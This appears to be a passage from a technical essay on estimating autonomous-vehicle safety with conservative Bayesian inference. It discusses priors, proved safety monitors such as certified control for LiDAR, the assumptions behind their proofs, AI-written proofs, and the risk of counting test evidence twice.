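Elicitation aims to make a judgement transparent, reproducible and less prone to bias, but it can't show that the judgement is correct. Experts learn to give accurate probabilities by finding out how their forecasts turned out, and no one yet knows whether a car's fatality rate was below 1 in 9 billion miles. Salako and Muhammad advise repeating the calculation for every value of *θ* that the assessor could defend. In the fatality example, the required distance varies by a factor of four as *θ* ranges from 50% to 90%.

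Salako and Muhammad treat the goal and the floor differently from *θ*. Engineers derive the goal by dividing the whole vehicle's safety requirements among its components. Salako and Muhammad support a floor for a classifier's errors by citing a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets and later benchmarks, all of which found persistent errors. An assessor who wants separate floors for false alarms and missed hazards needs evidence about each kind of error.

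Persistent errors in a learned component, such as a detector, are good evidence that its error probability is not as low as one in a billion, which makes the floor on that probability easier to defend. They also make the prior confidence harder to defend, because they are evidence against the component meeting any strict goal.

The assessor also needs to choose the floor more carefully than *θ* because she treats the floor as certain, so no test result can correct it. If she is unwilling to rule out smaller values, Salako and Muhammad say she should lower the floor, to zero if necessary. But with a floor of zero, a single failure permanently invalidates the claim.

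### Resting the confidence on a monitor

The main proposal for avoiding these difficulties is to take the prior confidence from a safety monitor. Zhao and colleagues observe that a monitor might not need machine learning, so engineers could specify and prove it like conventional software. They would base the initial value of *θ* on the share of similar past systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults. They would then reduce it somewhat to allow for doubts about the data, and failure-free simulation could raise it again.

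If the monitor is perfect with 95% probability, *θ* is 95%, even if nobody understands the network that drives the car. The difficulty is then getting a low enough *ε*, the failure probability that remains when the monitor works as specified. Suppose the driving system alone would have a fatal crash once in a million miles. The monitor would have to prevent about 99% of those crashes to reach the human rate, and 99.99% to reach the goal in the fatality example. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulations in heavy traffic, the monitor prevented between 60% and 75% of crashes, although the driving system was immature.

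Jackson and colleagues explain why a conventional monitor struggles to do better. It should be simple enough to verify, tolerant enough not to brake without good reason, and sensitive enough to act in time to prevent a collision. To be both tolerant and sensitive, it has to interpret the scene well, which takes the kind of complex perception that engineers can't verify. Automatic emergency braking is simple, but it may brake too late. Other designs rely on the car's full perception system, so the monitor is only as trustworthy as the networks in that system.

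Their solution, certified control, makes the main system prove its case. Take a car that wants to continue along its lane in snow. Its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from real objects. The main system removes the reflections it believes are snow. It sends the rest to the monitor in a "certificate", with digital signatures from the sensor so that it can't invent readings. The monitor then checks three things:

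- Every remaining point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are below a set limit.

Each point shows that the laser had a clear path to it. If all three checks pass, no obstacle within the stopping distance can be both wider and taller than the gaps. The monitor does not need to identify snow. If the main system wrongly removes the points on a fallen branch, the removal leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

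Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the path was clear and rejected them when the researchers altered the main system to ignore the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162, including libraries, for the part of the main system that produced the certificates. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a program to check the geometrical argument for up to 100 points.

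### What a proved monitor leaves out

An assessor could reasonably have high confidence in 32 proved lines, but to extend that confidence to the whole car, she also has to examine everything the proof assumes. Salako and Muhammad summarise Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety arguments, *Assurance 2.0*, as calling for more rigorous and continuous assurance, with probabilities for evidence and explicit treatment of "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail.

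Some defeaters for the LiDAR monitor are known gaps, which make *ε* larger:

- A tall, thin object can fit between the points.
- A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size look the same.
- The check does not cover traffic that is about to cross the car's path.
- The monitor blocks safe manoeuvres whenever the main system fails to produce a good certificate, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

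Others are doubts, which reduce *θ*. The sensor or the brakes may fail, or the main system may get the lane's position wrong. Jackson and colleagues designed separate certificates for lane detection, based partly on camera images, but had not verified the code that checks them. If the assessor gives each of five such doubts a 2% chance of invalidating the argument, she must lower her confidence by up to 10 percentage points.

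Littlewood and Rushby show how a monitor can work as designed and still be ineffective because of a flawed specification. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate computer monitored fuel levels independently, but the aircraft's warning system was designed to ignore its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties of the whole system that bear directly on safety, such as how much fuel is in each tank, because the requirements for individual components often contain the mistake.

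They also point out that false alarms and missed dangers contribute differently to risk. A monitor can miss a danger only when one arises, which may be rare, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. On a motorway, a monitor that runs ten times a second has many opportunities to cause unnecessary braking.

If the monitor itself uses learned perception, it can't plausibly be perfect, and we again have the problem of combining two systems that are only reliable. Zhao and colleagues note that a hard input is likely to make both fail. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the driving network may also hide them from the monitor's network. Retraining also becomes a concern again, because an imperfect monitor might not catch the new version's errors as reliably as the old one's, whereas a perfect monitor would catch both.

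Certified control handles hard cases better. In very heavy snow, too few points would remain for a valid certificate, so the car would stop instead of driving on blindly. But certified control also causes more unnecessary stops, and an assessor would need evidence about how dangerous those are.

### How far cheaper proofs help

Engineers keep proved software small partly because proofs take so much work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, which required about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. At that rate, proving the 2,162 lines that produced their LiDAR certificates would take five or six person-years.

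AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs about software, so producing them takes much less human effort. An assessor doesn't have to trust the model, because a computer checks each proof.

If proofs took less work, they could raise *θ* for a monitor and also allow the monitor to do more. With a few thousand proved lines instead of 32, it might filter snow itself. The assessor would still have to ask what the proof establishes. A monitor whose program is proved never to crash with a memory error could still approve a dangerous manoeuvre. A proof might also show that a snow filter follows its rule exactly, but not that the rule never removes a real branch.

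A perception network lacks a precise specification of what it should detect, and a better prover does not supply one. AI-written proofs therefore help most with conventional code around the network that previously took too much work to verify.

### Counting the same tests twice

An assessor who lacks prior evidence may be tempted to take it from the test record. For the vehicle in a restricted area, the goal is 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and the claimed bound is 10⁻³. Before testing, the assessor has 50% confidence that the vehicle meets the goal. It then drives 2,000 miles without a failure, which multiplies the worst-case odds that it meets the bound by about 6 and gives her 86% confidence in the bound. She needs about 3,270 failure-free miles in total to reach 95%.

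Suppose a colleague asks her afterwards for her "prior" confidence in the vehicle. The good record has impressed her, so she answers 86%. The colleague puts this into the formula with the same 2,000 miles, which multiplies the odds by 6 again and gives 97%, so the vehicle passes. The doubt has fallen from 14% to under 3%, although the vehicle has driven no more miles.

The 86% is wrong even as a starting point, because it is her worst-case confidence in the looser bound and the formula uses her confidence in the goal. Clean miles can't raise her worst-case confidence in the goal above 50%, because the failure rates she considers possible beyond the goal might all be just above it.

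In practice, it is harder to spot when the same evidence has been counted twice, once in the prior and once in the operational data. An expert may have followed the road tests before the elicitation, or developers may have adjusted a simulator to match the drives that later serve as operational evidence. Developers may also have tried several versions of the software and kept the one that did best on the test, so its record is partly luck. Salako and Muhammad have the assessor form her prior from evidence gathered before the operational data. A dated record of the prior and its supporting evidence would let a regulator check that order.

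### Modest goals and visible premises

These objections are strongest for fatalities. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can give credible evidence for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, which is the goal for the vehicle in a restricted area. Suppose that vehicle completes 23,000 failure-free miles in simulation, and the assessor is 80% confident that the real site is no harder for it than the simulation. If she again treats the simulation result as a probability, she has about 70% confidence that the vehicle meets the goal. She then needs about 2,300 failure-free miles on the site, which is only a small reduction from the 3,000 in the classical calculation, but she can defend every number in the argument.

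Conservative Bayesian inference also makes a weak premise harder to hide. An analyst who uses a uniform prior for a car's fatality rate has assumed a chance of about 1 in 92 million that the car matches human drivers, but never has to state that figure. The conservative method requires the analyst to state *θ*, *ε* and, after a failure, the floor. Zhao and colleagues describe how a nuclear operator might show its regulator each belief behind its overall confidence, so that the two can negotiate over those beliefs instead of the regulator having to trust the overall confidence. A regulator who finds 90% confidence unsupported can substitute 50% and ask for the additional 204 million miles.
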